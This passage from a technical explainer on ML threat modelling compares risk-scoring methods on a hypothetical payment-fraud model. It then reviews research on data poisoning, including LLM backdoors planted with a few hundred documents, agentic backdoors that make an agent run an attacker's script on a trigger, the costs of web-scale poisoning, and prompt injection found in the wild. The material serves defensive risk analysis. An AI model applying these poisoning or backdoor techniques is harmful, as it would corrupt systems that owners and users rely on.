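In a later simulation, *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) considers a different attacker, a dishonest operator of one cell that wants to serve more phones and earn more money. The operator knows how traffic steering works and can falsify its own cell's reports. It trains a surrogate, uses it to find reports that make its cell look better, and sends them to the network. With six cells and 50 phones, the dishonest cell served 248.5% more phones on average than it would have otherwise, or about three and a half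 times as many. The researchers also built a detector that identified malicious reports with 99.2% accuracy, so an operator able to carry out this attack might still get caught.

The survey *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026) still lists malicious apps, poisoned training data and altered inputs among the threats to O-RAN.

In the last part of their analysis, Habler and colleagues turn the match into a risk score:

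risk = effectiveness × impact × likelihood.

Effectiveness runs from 0 to 1 and comes from earlier research. Impact is a rating of the harm, with 10 for the most serious threat in their example. Likelihood is the attacker's average score, from 0 to 1, on the capabilities the attack requires. For a malicious phone, white-box poisoning scores highest, at 1 × 10 × 0.790 = 7.90. The decision-based attack they demonstrated scores at most 3.64.

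An average can hide a missing capability. If an attack requires ten capabilities and the attacker scores 0.9 on nine and 0 on the tenth, the attack is impossible, but the average is still 0.81. The worksheet seems to correct for this in some cases. It gives 0 to all four attacks that require the model's scores, because only decisions are visible on a phone, and to two attacks that require training data.

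It makes no such correction for white-box poisoning, which its own matrix appears to rule out for phones. The worksheet assumes that the attacker can get the model because O-RAN software is open. But it also records that the operator keeps retraining the model from scratch on new data, so the parameters in use would probably differ from any the attacker downloaded. The downloaded model might be a good surrogate, but poisoning guided by a surrogate is not white-box poisoning. White-box poisoning's top place in the ranking therefore depends on a doubtful entry for what an attacker using a phone knows.

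## Step five: rank the threats

An attack that fits an attacker's profile may never happen, and if it does, it may fail or cost very little. The customer with 100 accounts can attempt evasion, model extraction and poisoning, but the payment company probably can't defend against all of them at once. To decide where to start, it can estimate what each threat costs in an average year:

expected yearly loss = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success

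A threat can be high on one of these numbers and low on another. Customers might try to get a fraudulent payment past the model every other day and gain $500 each time they succeed. A dishonest analyst might turn up once in 20 years and cost the company $1 million.

Most published methods for ranking attacks on machine learning build a score from expert opinion, experimental results, or both, rather than estimating these numbers directly.

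### Comparing attacks two at a time

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, by Bitton, Maman and colleagues, adapts the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to grade flaws in ordinary software. Experts find it easier to compare two things than to rank twenty, so the method relies on pairwise comparisons, using a technique called the analytic hierarchy process. It has six steps:

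1. Break severity into parts. The top level has the access and knowledge an attack requires, its complexity, its impact and its performance. Lower levels divide these into single items, such as access to the training data.
2. Ask each expert to compare pairs of items under the same heading. One question is whether an attacker would find it harder to get surrogate data or access to a sensor, and by how much, on a nine-level scale.
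3. Turn each expert's comparisons into weights.
4. Check that each expert's answers are consistent with one another.
5. Check that the experts agree, and average their weights.
6. Score each attack with a weighted average of the items that describe it.

For the third step, suppose an expert judges access to the model 3 times as hard to get as access to the training data, which is 3 times as hard as access to a sensor. The expert also judges the model 5 times as hard as the sensor. With three items, each weight is proportional to the geometric mean of its row:

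| | Model | Training data | Sensor | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 0.64 |
| Training data | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Sensor | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

These answers are slightly inconsistent, because 3 × 3 is 9 and the expert said 5. A "consistency ratio" compares the mismatch with what random answers would produce. The ratio here is about 0.03, but it would have been about 0.48 if the expert had called the model and the sensor equally hard to reach. Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise their answers whenever the ratio was above 0.1.

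Eight experts completed the questionnaire. Their agreement was 0.75 on Kendall's W, a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers count anything above 0.6 as strong. Among the kinds of access, access to the deployed model received by far the largest weight. The published list of these weights is one value short, but it matches the text if the first value, 0.144, belongs to the model. Training data then has a weight of 0.037, seeing decisions 0.020 and surrogate data 0.004. An attack is rated less severe if it requires items that are hard to get. The weights for access and knowledge add up to about 0.50, compared with 0.17 for impact.

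Evasion using only the model's decisions, evasion through a surrogate, and model extraction scored highest because they require little from the attacker. Poisoning scored low despite its impact, because the attacker has to write to the training set.

That reasoning doesn't hold for the payment company, where any customer can add to the training set by making a payment. The impact items are also kinds of harm, such as tampering or disclosure, without amounts, so tampering that costs $500 gets the same impact weight as tampering that costs $400,000.

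The two checks on the experts are weaker than they look. Everyone passed the consistency check because anyone who failed had to change their answers. The experts could also agree with each other and still be wrong, and nobody compared their scores with real attacks.

### Multiplying the factors

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) uses published success rates as well as expert judgment. Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about it and one kind of attacker, after a language model has rewritten the questions to suit the system. The answers become scores from 0 to 1 for how easily the attacker can meet each requirement of an attack and how badly each kind of harm would hurt the owner. A prepared table lists each attack's requirements and harms, and a dataset supplies success rates from papers published since 2010.

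The first calculation multiplies the scores of all the requirements of an attack a, including how easily the attacker can deliver it:

F(a) = Π Score(f)

Digital and physical versions of an attack get separate values of F. The method then puts each value on a logarithmic scale and stretches the results to run from 0 to 1:

N(a) = ( log(F(a) + ε) − min ) / ( max − min )

Here ε is a small number used to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest logarithms among the attacks on the list.

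The method then estimates the success rate. If the dataset has no exact match for the system, the method averages the rates from looser matches and gives closer ones more weight. For example, if close matches average 85% with a weight of 3 and looser ones average 65% with a weight of 1, the estimate is (3 × 0.85 + 1 × 0.65) / 4 = 0.80.

The likelihood of each version is its N times its success rate, and the two combine as

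L = 1 − (1 − L_digital)(1 − L_physical).

The final score is 10 × L × I, where I is the impact, and the maximum is 10. The paper prints I as Π(1 − Score(i)), but this would make an attack's score fall as its harm grew, which is the opposite of what the text describes. I = 1 − Π(1 − Score(i)) fits the text.

Suppose N is 0.9 for evasion by the fraud attacker, the success rate is 0.80 and the attack has no physical version. The likelihood is then 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. If the company rates two harms at 0.7 and 0.4, the impact is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, and the score is 10 × 0.72 × 0.82 ≈ 5.9.

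FRAME multiplies its factors, so an attacker with no way to meet one requirement gets F = 0, whereas the average in the O-RAN risk score could hide a missing capability. A separate rule in FRAME sets score-based and white-box attacks to zero if the attacker sees only decisions.

The stretching always gives the least feasible attack on the list N = 0, even if it is quite possible, and the most feasible N = 1, even if it is very hard. A score of 5.9 can therefore mean different things on different systems. The logarithm also shrinks large differences in feasibility. If ε is 0.000001 and the list runs from impossible to completely feasible, attacks with F = 0.5 and F = 0.05 get N = 0.95 and N = 0.78.

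### A sample score and its validation

Shapira and colleagues analyze a model that an online shop uses to decide which product reviews to display first. The attacker poses as a buyer and submits reviews. The researchers also show the scores after adversarial retraining, which means training the model on correctly labeled attack examples.

| Attack | Score | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion using decisions | 5.984 | 1.795 |
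| Evasion through a surrogate | 5.593 | 1.678 |
| Slowing the system, using its response times | 2.849 | 2.849 |
| Slowing the system through a surrogate | 2.737 | 2.737 |
| Model extraction using decisions | 2.682 | 2.682 |

The calculation moves both kinds of evasion from the top of the list to the bottom after retraining. But it multiplies the old score by the new success rate, 5.984 × 0.3 ≈ 1.795, when the old score already includes the old success rate. It should replace the old rate with the new one. If evasion had succeeded 60% of the time before retraining, the new score would be 5.984 × 0.3 / 0.6 ≈ 2.99, and evasion would still be first. The researchers kept the questionnaire answers confidential, so outsiders can't check whether it should be.

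They validated the method on six real systems, including the review model, a malware filter for email and the traffic-steering system from O-RAN. Developers of each system completed the questionnaire, looked at the five highest-ranked attacks and said whether they agreed. Three experts then discussed each ranking and rated it. The average rating for overall accuracy was 9 out of 10.

The experts saw the rankings before they gave their opinions, which probably made agreement more likely. A stricter test would compare the rankings with ones the experts made before seeing them. A language model extracted the success rates from the papers, and its average accuracy was 0.8 in a manual check of 50 records. More than half of the papers were about computer vision, so a payment company would often depend on loose matches.

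The experts suggested one change, adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since a large number may attract attention. Even with that change, FRAME's "likelihood" would describe how likely an attack is to work if someone tries it, not how many people try.

### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

Estimating attempts can start with finding out how often attackers have the access they need. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI and received 201 complete responses. They recruited participants from April to July 2023 through social media, online communities and personal contacts. The 43 questions covered participants' background, their experience of security, and who could access the data and model in one of their projects.

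The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, let third parties both submit inputs and see outputs. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access. In 7.4% of cases, third parties could submit inputs but not see outputs, like the myopic attacker on a 5G network. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, while 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion.

Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published attacks need:

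| Queries | Participants who allow this many | Black-box evasion papers | Model-stealing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 100,000 queries, but few systems have a limit in that range. An attack that needs 100 queries would be within the limit for about 29% of the participants, and one that needs 100,000 would be within it for about 17%. The difference is fairly small because so many systems have no limit.

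Only 6.6% of participants said a third party could access their training data, and 71.6% said nobody outside could. But some of the second group collected their data from public sources, where an attacker might alter it before they collect it. In that group, 47.1% used no public data, and 10% took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 assumed an attacker who alters 10% to 30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of participants reported a share of public data in that range.

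These figures could mislead the payment company. Grosse and colleagues counted clients, like employees, as people inside the company, so the "third party" figures exclude attackers who are customers. A payment company could truthfully report that no third party can touch its training data, even though customers add to it every day. Also, only 4.8% of the sample, or about 13 people, worked in finance and insurance.

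The answers are also self-reported, mostly from Europe and North America, and more than three years old. The researchers didn't recruit people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so the survey reveals little about companies that build on someone else's language model. It does correct the common assumption that an attacker always has plenty of data and queries. But a system that allows unlimited queries may never attract an attacker, and the survey doesn't show how often that happens.

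### When a more robust model is worth its cost

A robust model is one that an attacker can't easily fool by altering its inputs. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and they cost more to train. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies would lose more from these drawbacks than from attacks.

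Their argument uses a break-even formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. The two models cost the same when

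c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a·p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a·p(1 − A + z).

Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that the company should accept:

z = c_a·p·A / ( c_n(1 − p) + c_a·p )

If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, this becomes z = pA. With 95% accuracy and 1% of predictions under attack, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate.

The payment company handles about 52 million payments a year. Suppose 200 of them are evasion attempts, each successful attempt costs $500, each ordinary mistake costs $5, and the model is 95% accurate. The company should give up no more than 0.037 percentage points of accuracy for a robust model. This limit leaves out the cost of training, and Raff and colleagues estimate that a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary one.

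They also judge how realistic each kind of attack is for an average company. They consider white-box attacks impractical, because someone with that much access has easier ways to do harm, and poisoning unrealistic for outsiders. Extraction and other privacy attacks could happen, but the company can reduce the risk with other tools, such as adding carefully chosen noise to the model's answers. They call evasion with partial or black-box knowledge realistic. These ratings are their own judgments, based on values of p like "low" and "medium" rather than on measurements.

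Cheaper measures could reduce the number of attacks without changing the model. A company can require users to prove their identity, or retrain so often that an attack soon stops working. It can also attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label to reveal later tampering. Signatures wouldn't stop the fraud customer, whose payments are already misleading when the company first records them.

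In one of the eight case studies by Raff and colleagues, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues would have used fingerprints or, better still, in-person registration and a cryptographic key. They don't suggest a more robust face-recognition model.

They name exceptions, including governments, banks and other financial institutions, and companies whose models many customers build into their own products. The payment company is probably one of these exceptions. This means that p or c_a in the formula is higher than usual, but the company still has to estimate both to decide whether a robust model is worth buying.

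Their case is weaker on model theft. They argue that stealing a model takes so much effort that a thief might as well build one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models, to improve their own models. If Anthropic's account of its competitors is right, some companies find copying worthwhile, at least when the target is expensive to build. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account might not have stopped them.

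### Few attacks, or few that anyone notices?

Raff and colleagues found no real cases of poisoning by an attacker with black-box or partial knowledge, and suggest that such attacks are too difficult. But victims may also fail to notice them. When the payment company discovers that it approved a fraudulent payment, it can't easily tell whether someone deliberately fooled the model or the model made a mistake.

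The effect of poor detection can be large. If a company suffers λ independent attacks a year on average and detects a share d of them, the chance that it detects none in a year is

P(none detected) = e^(−λd).

With an average of five attacks a year and a 10% detection rate, the chance of detecting none in a year is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The company would therefore report a year without attacks more often than not. At the same detection rate, we can conclude with 95% confidence from a year without a detected attack only that the average is no more than about 30 attacks a year.

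Nobody seems to have a good figure for d. Grosse and colleagues asked about it, but the responses clustered around the middle of a scale from 1 to 100, so they decided they couldn't use the data.

If the payment company's 200 evasion attempts were only a tenth of the real number, the acceptable loss of accuracy would rise from 0.037 to about 0.36 percentage points. Robustness might then be worth considering. But the company needs some evidence about how many attempts it misses, because the mere possibility of missed attempts can justify almost any number.

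Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of predictions by hand, which puts an upper limit on p. This works poorly when attacks are rare. If the company checked 10,000 random payments and found no attacks, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that there were fewer than about 15,600 a year. It would learn more by checking the payments most likely to be attacks, such as those from groups of accounts that share a device or an address. It could also have its own staff attempt attacks and count how many are caught, which would also tell it more than the random sample.

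Data from 2026 gives a better picture of attempts at one kind of attack, indirect prompt injection. Google searched for it in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many of the first matches were harmless, such as research papers and security articles that quoted prompt injections as examples. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers used the Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. The remaining cases included pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious instructions.

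Detections of malicious prompt injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary in daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild*. Google found few advanced attacks and took this as a sign that attackers hadn't yet used recent research on a large scale, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google's search didn't cover social media. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also finds that prompt injections are already present on the web.

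Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports a steeper increase, with detections of longer malicious inputs rising about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts the company observed. Check Point sells security products, and its customers may not be typical. The 32% increase was also in web pages rather than prompts, so the two increases are not directly comparable. Neither figure covers how many attempts succeeded or what they cost, so they can help estimate only the first number in the expected-loss formula.

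### Do AI tools make attacks easier?

If an attack needs less skill, more people can try it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with generative models to using them on an "industrial scale". This is evidence that attackers use the models, but these attackers may be experts who use them to work faster. To show that the models lower the skill required, researchers would need to compare what beginners achieve with and without them.

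The evidence about cost is more direct. Check Point Research reports that attackers can now cheaply produce convincing fake voices, faces, documents and live video, so the fraud at the Chinese tax office would presumably cost less to attempt today. Google forecasts that automation will make prompt injection cheaper and more common.

For the payment company, cheaper tools would mostly increase the number of attempts and perhaps the success rate. If they doubled evasion attempts and changed nothing else, the expected loss from evasion would also double. Their effect on poisoning is less clear, because the attacker still has to fund the payments and wait for the company to retrain.

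### A ranking for the payment company

The company can now estimate the yearly cost of three threats. The numbers are only illustrative. For evasion, the company counts attempts to get a profitable fraudulent payment approved, but not the small payments an attacker makes to test the model. For poisoning, it counts whole campaigns. Insider misuse covers harm by someone like the dishonest analyst.

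| Threat | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 0.5 | 0.2 | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Insider misuse | 0.05 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $25,000 |
| Evasion | 200 | 0.1 | $500 | $10,000 |

The analyst knows far more than the customers and is more likely to succeed on any one attempt, but ranks second because such cases are rare. Ranking attackers by what they know would have put the analyst first. The method of Bitton and colleagues would probably have ranked evasion above poisoning, because it lowers poisoning's score for needing a kind of access that these customers already have.

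Expected loss treats many small losses and one large loss as equal if their averages match. The company would suffer about 20 successful evasions a year, which it can treat as a running cost. Insider misuse would succeed about once in 40 years and cost the company $1 million. If a loss of that size could put the company out of business, it should deal with insider misuse first, even if evasion has the higher expected loss.

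The single figures also look more certain than they are. The company might have reasonable records of attempted evasion but only a guess about poisoning. Replacing the uncertain inputs with ranges gives:

| Threat | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | $400,000 | $4,000 to $160,000 |
| Insider misuse | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $5,000 to $50,000 |
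| Evasion | 100 to 400 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $500 | $2,500 to $40,000 |

The loss ranges for poisoning and evasion overlap between $4,000 and $40,000, so the company can't be sure which threat should rank higher. Poisoning is the better guess, because it costs more about 74% of the time if the two losses are independent and each is spread evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale. The 74% figure depends on that assumed spread, for which the company has little evidence.

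The company could narrow one of the ranges by poisoning a copy of its own model and measuring how often the attack works. If the chance of success were 0.4, poisoning would cost between $16,000 and $160,000 a year, a range that still overlaps with the one for evasion. The remaining uncertainty is about how often anyone tries the attack, which an experiment on the model can't measure.

The company may not need to rank the two threats before acting. Detecting that one person controls 100 accounts would make both evasion and poisoning harder. If this halved the expected loss from each, it would save $25,000 a year using the single estimates, but only $3,250 using the low end of both ranges. The company should therefore do it if it costs $3,000 a year. At $20,000 a year, the decision depends on the uncertain numbers, and better estimates would be worth paying for.

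Recognising linked accounts would not protect against the analyst, but the company could have a second person approve every corrected label. With at most 50 corrections a week, this might take an hour a week.

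## When the attacker can reach the training data

Poisoning came first in the payment company's ranking, but an attacker profile written for a deployed model doesn't cover it. In such a profile, the model is fixed, so the attacker can change the input x but not h_θ. An attacker who can change the training data can also change θ, and therefore the model.

An attacker that can change the training data can help create the weakness it later uses, whereas in evasion it has to find an input that the model already gets wrong. By poisoning the data, it can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in the input. The attacker then knows something about the model that the owner doesn't, even if it has never seen the model's parameters. The owner's usual tests probably won't reveal the backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger.

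For the fraud attacker, weekly retraining adds something to every part of the profile:

| Part | If the model never retrained | With weekly retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | What the attacker has at the outset | Also any weakness it has planted |
| Observation | Decisions on its own payments | Also how those decisions change after each retraining |
| Influence | 9 of the 20 fields on 2,000 payments a week | Also some of the labels and, through the training data, the parameters |

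If a model is trained only once, an attacker can't revise its data after seeing the effect. The fraud model is retrained, so its attacker can make payments, wait for the new model, check whether the decisions have changed and adjust the next payments. Continual updates would shorten that wait.

### One optimisation inside another

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write poisoning as a two-level optimisation problem:

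maximise W(D′, θ*) over D_p, subject to θ* ∈ arg min_θ L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ).

- D_tr is the clean training data, with n records.
- D_p is the attacker's data, with p records.
- L is the loss that the owner's training procedure minimises, and arg min_θ means the values of θ that make it smallest.
- θ* is the set of parameters that training produces from the combined data.
- D′ is clean data on which the attacker judges the result.
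- W measures how well the trained model serves the attacker on D′.

The owner solves the inner problem, on the right, by training as usual. The attacker solves the outer problem by choosing records that will make this training go wrong. If the attacker wants the model to be wrong in general, W is the error on all of D′. If it wants particular mistakes, W covers only the inputs the attacker cares about. An attacker without D_tr uses similar data of its own in the inner problem.

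Suppose a model predicts the same number θ for everyone, and training sets θ to the average of the training values, which all lie between 0 and 1. Nine clean values average 0.2, and the attacker adds one value y. Training then gives θ* = (9 × 0.2 + y) / 10. To make the error as large as possible, the attacker chooses y = 1, which moves θ from 0.2 to 0.28.

With a realistic model the best choice is harder to see, so Jagielski and colleagues improve the attack records step by step. For each record x_c, they calculate

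∇_{x_c} W = (∇_{x_c} θ)ᵀ · ∇_θ W.

The first factor describes how retraining would shift the parameters if the record changed slightly, and the second describes how W responds to that shift. Linear regression has an exact formula for the first factor, but neural networks generally require approximations, which makes the attack harder to compute. The attacker moves the record in the direction that raises W, retrains the model, goes on to the next record, and stops when W hardly changes.

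### The damage to regression models

Jagielski and colleagues attacked linear regression models that predicted house prices, loan interest rates, and doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The attacker added records that made up between 4% and 20% of the resulting training set. In the worst case, the mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the unpoisoned model.

Poisoning 20% of the records in the warfarin data changed patients' predicted doses by a median of 139% for one type of regression, and by at least 359% for one patient in ten. Poisoning 8% still produced a median change of about 75%. These figures come from stored records, and a doctor would presumably notice a dose several times too high.

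Keeping the training data secret gave these models little reliable protection. A simpler version of the attack used only the averages and correlations of the data, plus some queries to the model. It added records at the extremes of the allowed range, like y = 1 in the averaging example. It was usually weaker than the full attack, but took a fraction of a second instead of minutes. The researchers also prepared attacks using substitute data, and most of these did about as well as attacks prepared using the real training set. The clearest exception, on house prices, produced only 48% of the original attack's error.

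### Should the profile record a share or a count?

In the averaging example, the attacker's record moves θ by its share of the data times its distance from the clean average, or 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With 90 clean values instead of nine, the same record moves θ by less than 0.009. If every model worked this way, an owner could make poisoning harder by collecting more clean data.

Earlier research on language models mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models learn from hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so even 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of tokens, which is a lot of text for an outsider to plant.

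Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, of all four sizes, received about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, so the larger ones saw far more clean text. The rest were of the two smallest sizes and received half or double that amount per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

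The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size. With 20 training tokens per parameter, those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's, yet the attack worked about as well on both.

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a backdoor that switched the model's answers from English to German succeeded more than 80% of the time once the data contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000 made little difference. The required number did depend on the training settings. In the smallest set, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

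Further training could weaken the backdoors. Between 50 and 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly reduced the effect on GPT-3.5-turbo, but an owner who didn't know what the attacker had planted might not think to include such examples. The researchers didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a language model into an assistant. The backdoors produced simple behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, and Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

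### What later experiments found

*SilentCall* (2026) supports measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but finds that an attacker needs many more of them. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, the researchers tried to plant a hidden misuse of the model's software tools. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached their success threshold of 90%, and even 750 failed when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' test.

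The threshold can also depend on the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared two models from one family and found that the larger one needed fewer poisoned examples, although the paper tested each of the higher counts only once on that model.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the hardest behaviour so far. They wanted an agent, a language model that issues commands on a user's computer, to download and run an attacker's script whenever a trigger appeared in its input. They poisoned only the first stage of training and used clean data in the later stages, which taught the model to use tools and behave safely. Poisoned documents that stated the rule linking the trigger to the script in ordinary prose worked better than documents that imitated the conversation the attacker wanted.

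The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and 0.1% of the data was poisoned. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. With a rare string of characters as the trigger, it did so on 10.5%. On a single try, the rates were 50.9% with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string.

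But 0.1% of this data was roughly 500,000 documents, going by the paper's counts at lower rates. Hu and colleagues also ran five tests with 250 documents, and the attack failed completely in all of them. Their runs with 50,000 documents and the rare trigger don't fit either measure well:

| Model size | Training tokens | Attacker's share | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
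| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three results should be similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and the smallest model should have been the easiest to poison if only their share of the training data mattered. But each row is a single run, and results vary widely by chance. In three runs at 0.1% that differed only in their random seed, the 4-billion-parameter model's result ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. Writing "250 documents" into every profile as the amount an attacker needs would be a mistake.

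For an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general, the share still seems to be the better measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures Δ, the relative increase in a language model's perplexity on clean text. (Perplexity is higher when the model predicts text less well.) It finds that approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants change with the model's size and the length of training.

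A plausible explanation for the difference is that clean data dilutes poisoned data only when the two conflict. If the attacker wants to cause general damage, the whole training set counteracts the poison. If the attacker uses a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, no clean examples counteract it, so the attacker supplies all the relevant data however large the training set is. The attacker still has to supply enough examples for the model to learn how to respond to the trigger. The influence entry should therefore give the number of poisoned examples, their share of all the data, and their share of the part that the attacker wants to affect.

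### Getting text into a web-scale training set

In the experiments with language models, researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real outsider has to find a way to get them there, and Anthropic thinks getting them there limits attackers more than the number of documents does.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that poisoning training data was practical. Some datasets consist of links instead of files, so an attacker can buy expired web addresses and change what a later download contains. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, at roughly $60. That share is about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues also studied poisoning through edits to Wikipedia.

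Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, look at the rest of the web, where an attacker could post comments on other people's pages. They simulated this on stored copies of pages and estimated the chance that a comment reaches the training data:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

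= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 comments. But a person or a program can see whether a page takes comments before trying to post one. Without the first factor, the rate is about 4%, so the attacker would need to post roughly 6,300 comments on pages that accept them.

These numbers could make the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may teach a model much less than 250 documents. The formula also has no term for moderators who delete comments.

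Graf and colleagues separately tested whether such text affects a model. They added passages that favoured one company over a rival to the training data, and the models came to favour that company. Later training on clean instructions removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with their backdoor, so we can't assume that larger models are always easier or always harder to poison.

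### Where the fraud attacker puts its 2,000 payments

The fraud attacker can reach the training data much more easily, because every payment the company approves enters it. The attacker's 2,000 payments are only 0.2% of a week's data, but if it makes them all in one category with 10,000 payments a week, such as one kind of gift card, they are 20% of that category.

Suppose customers dispute 400 of the other 8,000 payments, which gives the category a fraud rate of 5%. The attacker makes 2,000 payments and disputes none of them. The company labels them all legitimate, and the fraud rate in the training data falls to 400 / 10,000 = 4%. The attacker has moved the rate by only one percentage point, even with 20% of the data. It could do more damage by disputing all 2,000, which would raise the rate to 24% and might lead the model to decline honest customers, but 2,000 disputes from 100 accounts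 would be hard to overlook.

The attacker can have a larger effect by choosing a narrower target. If only 100 other payments combine that gift card with a certain type of delivery address, and customers dispute 20 of them, the fraud rate for the combination is 20%. Adding 2,000 undisputed payments lowers it to 20 / 2,100, or about 1%. However, the company must approve the attacker's payments for this to work, and it would probably decline many that look this risky. A combination that hardly anyone uses would suit the attacker better. Little in the training data would lead the model to decline it at first, and the attacker supplies nearly all the examples from which the model learns that such payments are safe. The attacker can then use the combination with stolen cards, where it works much like a trigger.

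The effect of poisoning also depends on the length of the company's training window. If each retraining used the past year of payments, one week of poisoning would make up only about 0.4% of the category, but it would stay in the training data for a year. An attacker who poisoned the data every week would still hold 20%, with 104,000 payments in the window.

### Provenance, filtering and label delays

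Data provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who has changed it. It can shrink the attacker's domain of influence, because it lets the owner exclude a source, limit how much any source contributes, or remove a source's data later and retrain. For example, the payment company could limit each customer to 100 payments a week in a category's training data. The fraud attacker's accounts make 20 payments each, so the limit wouldn't affect them. But if the company recognised that one person held all 100 accounts, the limit would cut the attacker's contribution from 2,000 payments to 100, or from 20% of the category to about 1.2%.

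On the web, provenance often identifies the site but not the person who wrote the text. A stranger's comment on a respected newspaper's page can look like the newspaper's own text. When a web address expires, a new owner can take it over and replace the files under the same name. Stored fingerprints of the original files would reveal the change, but neither fingerprints nor signatures can reveal poison that was there from the start.

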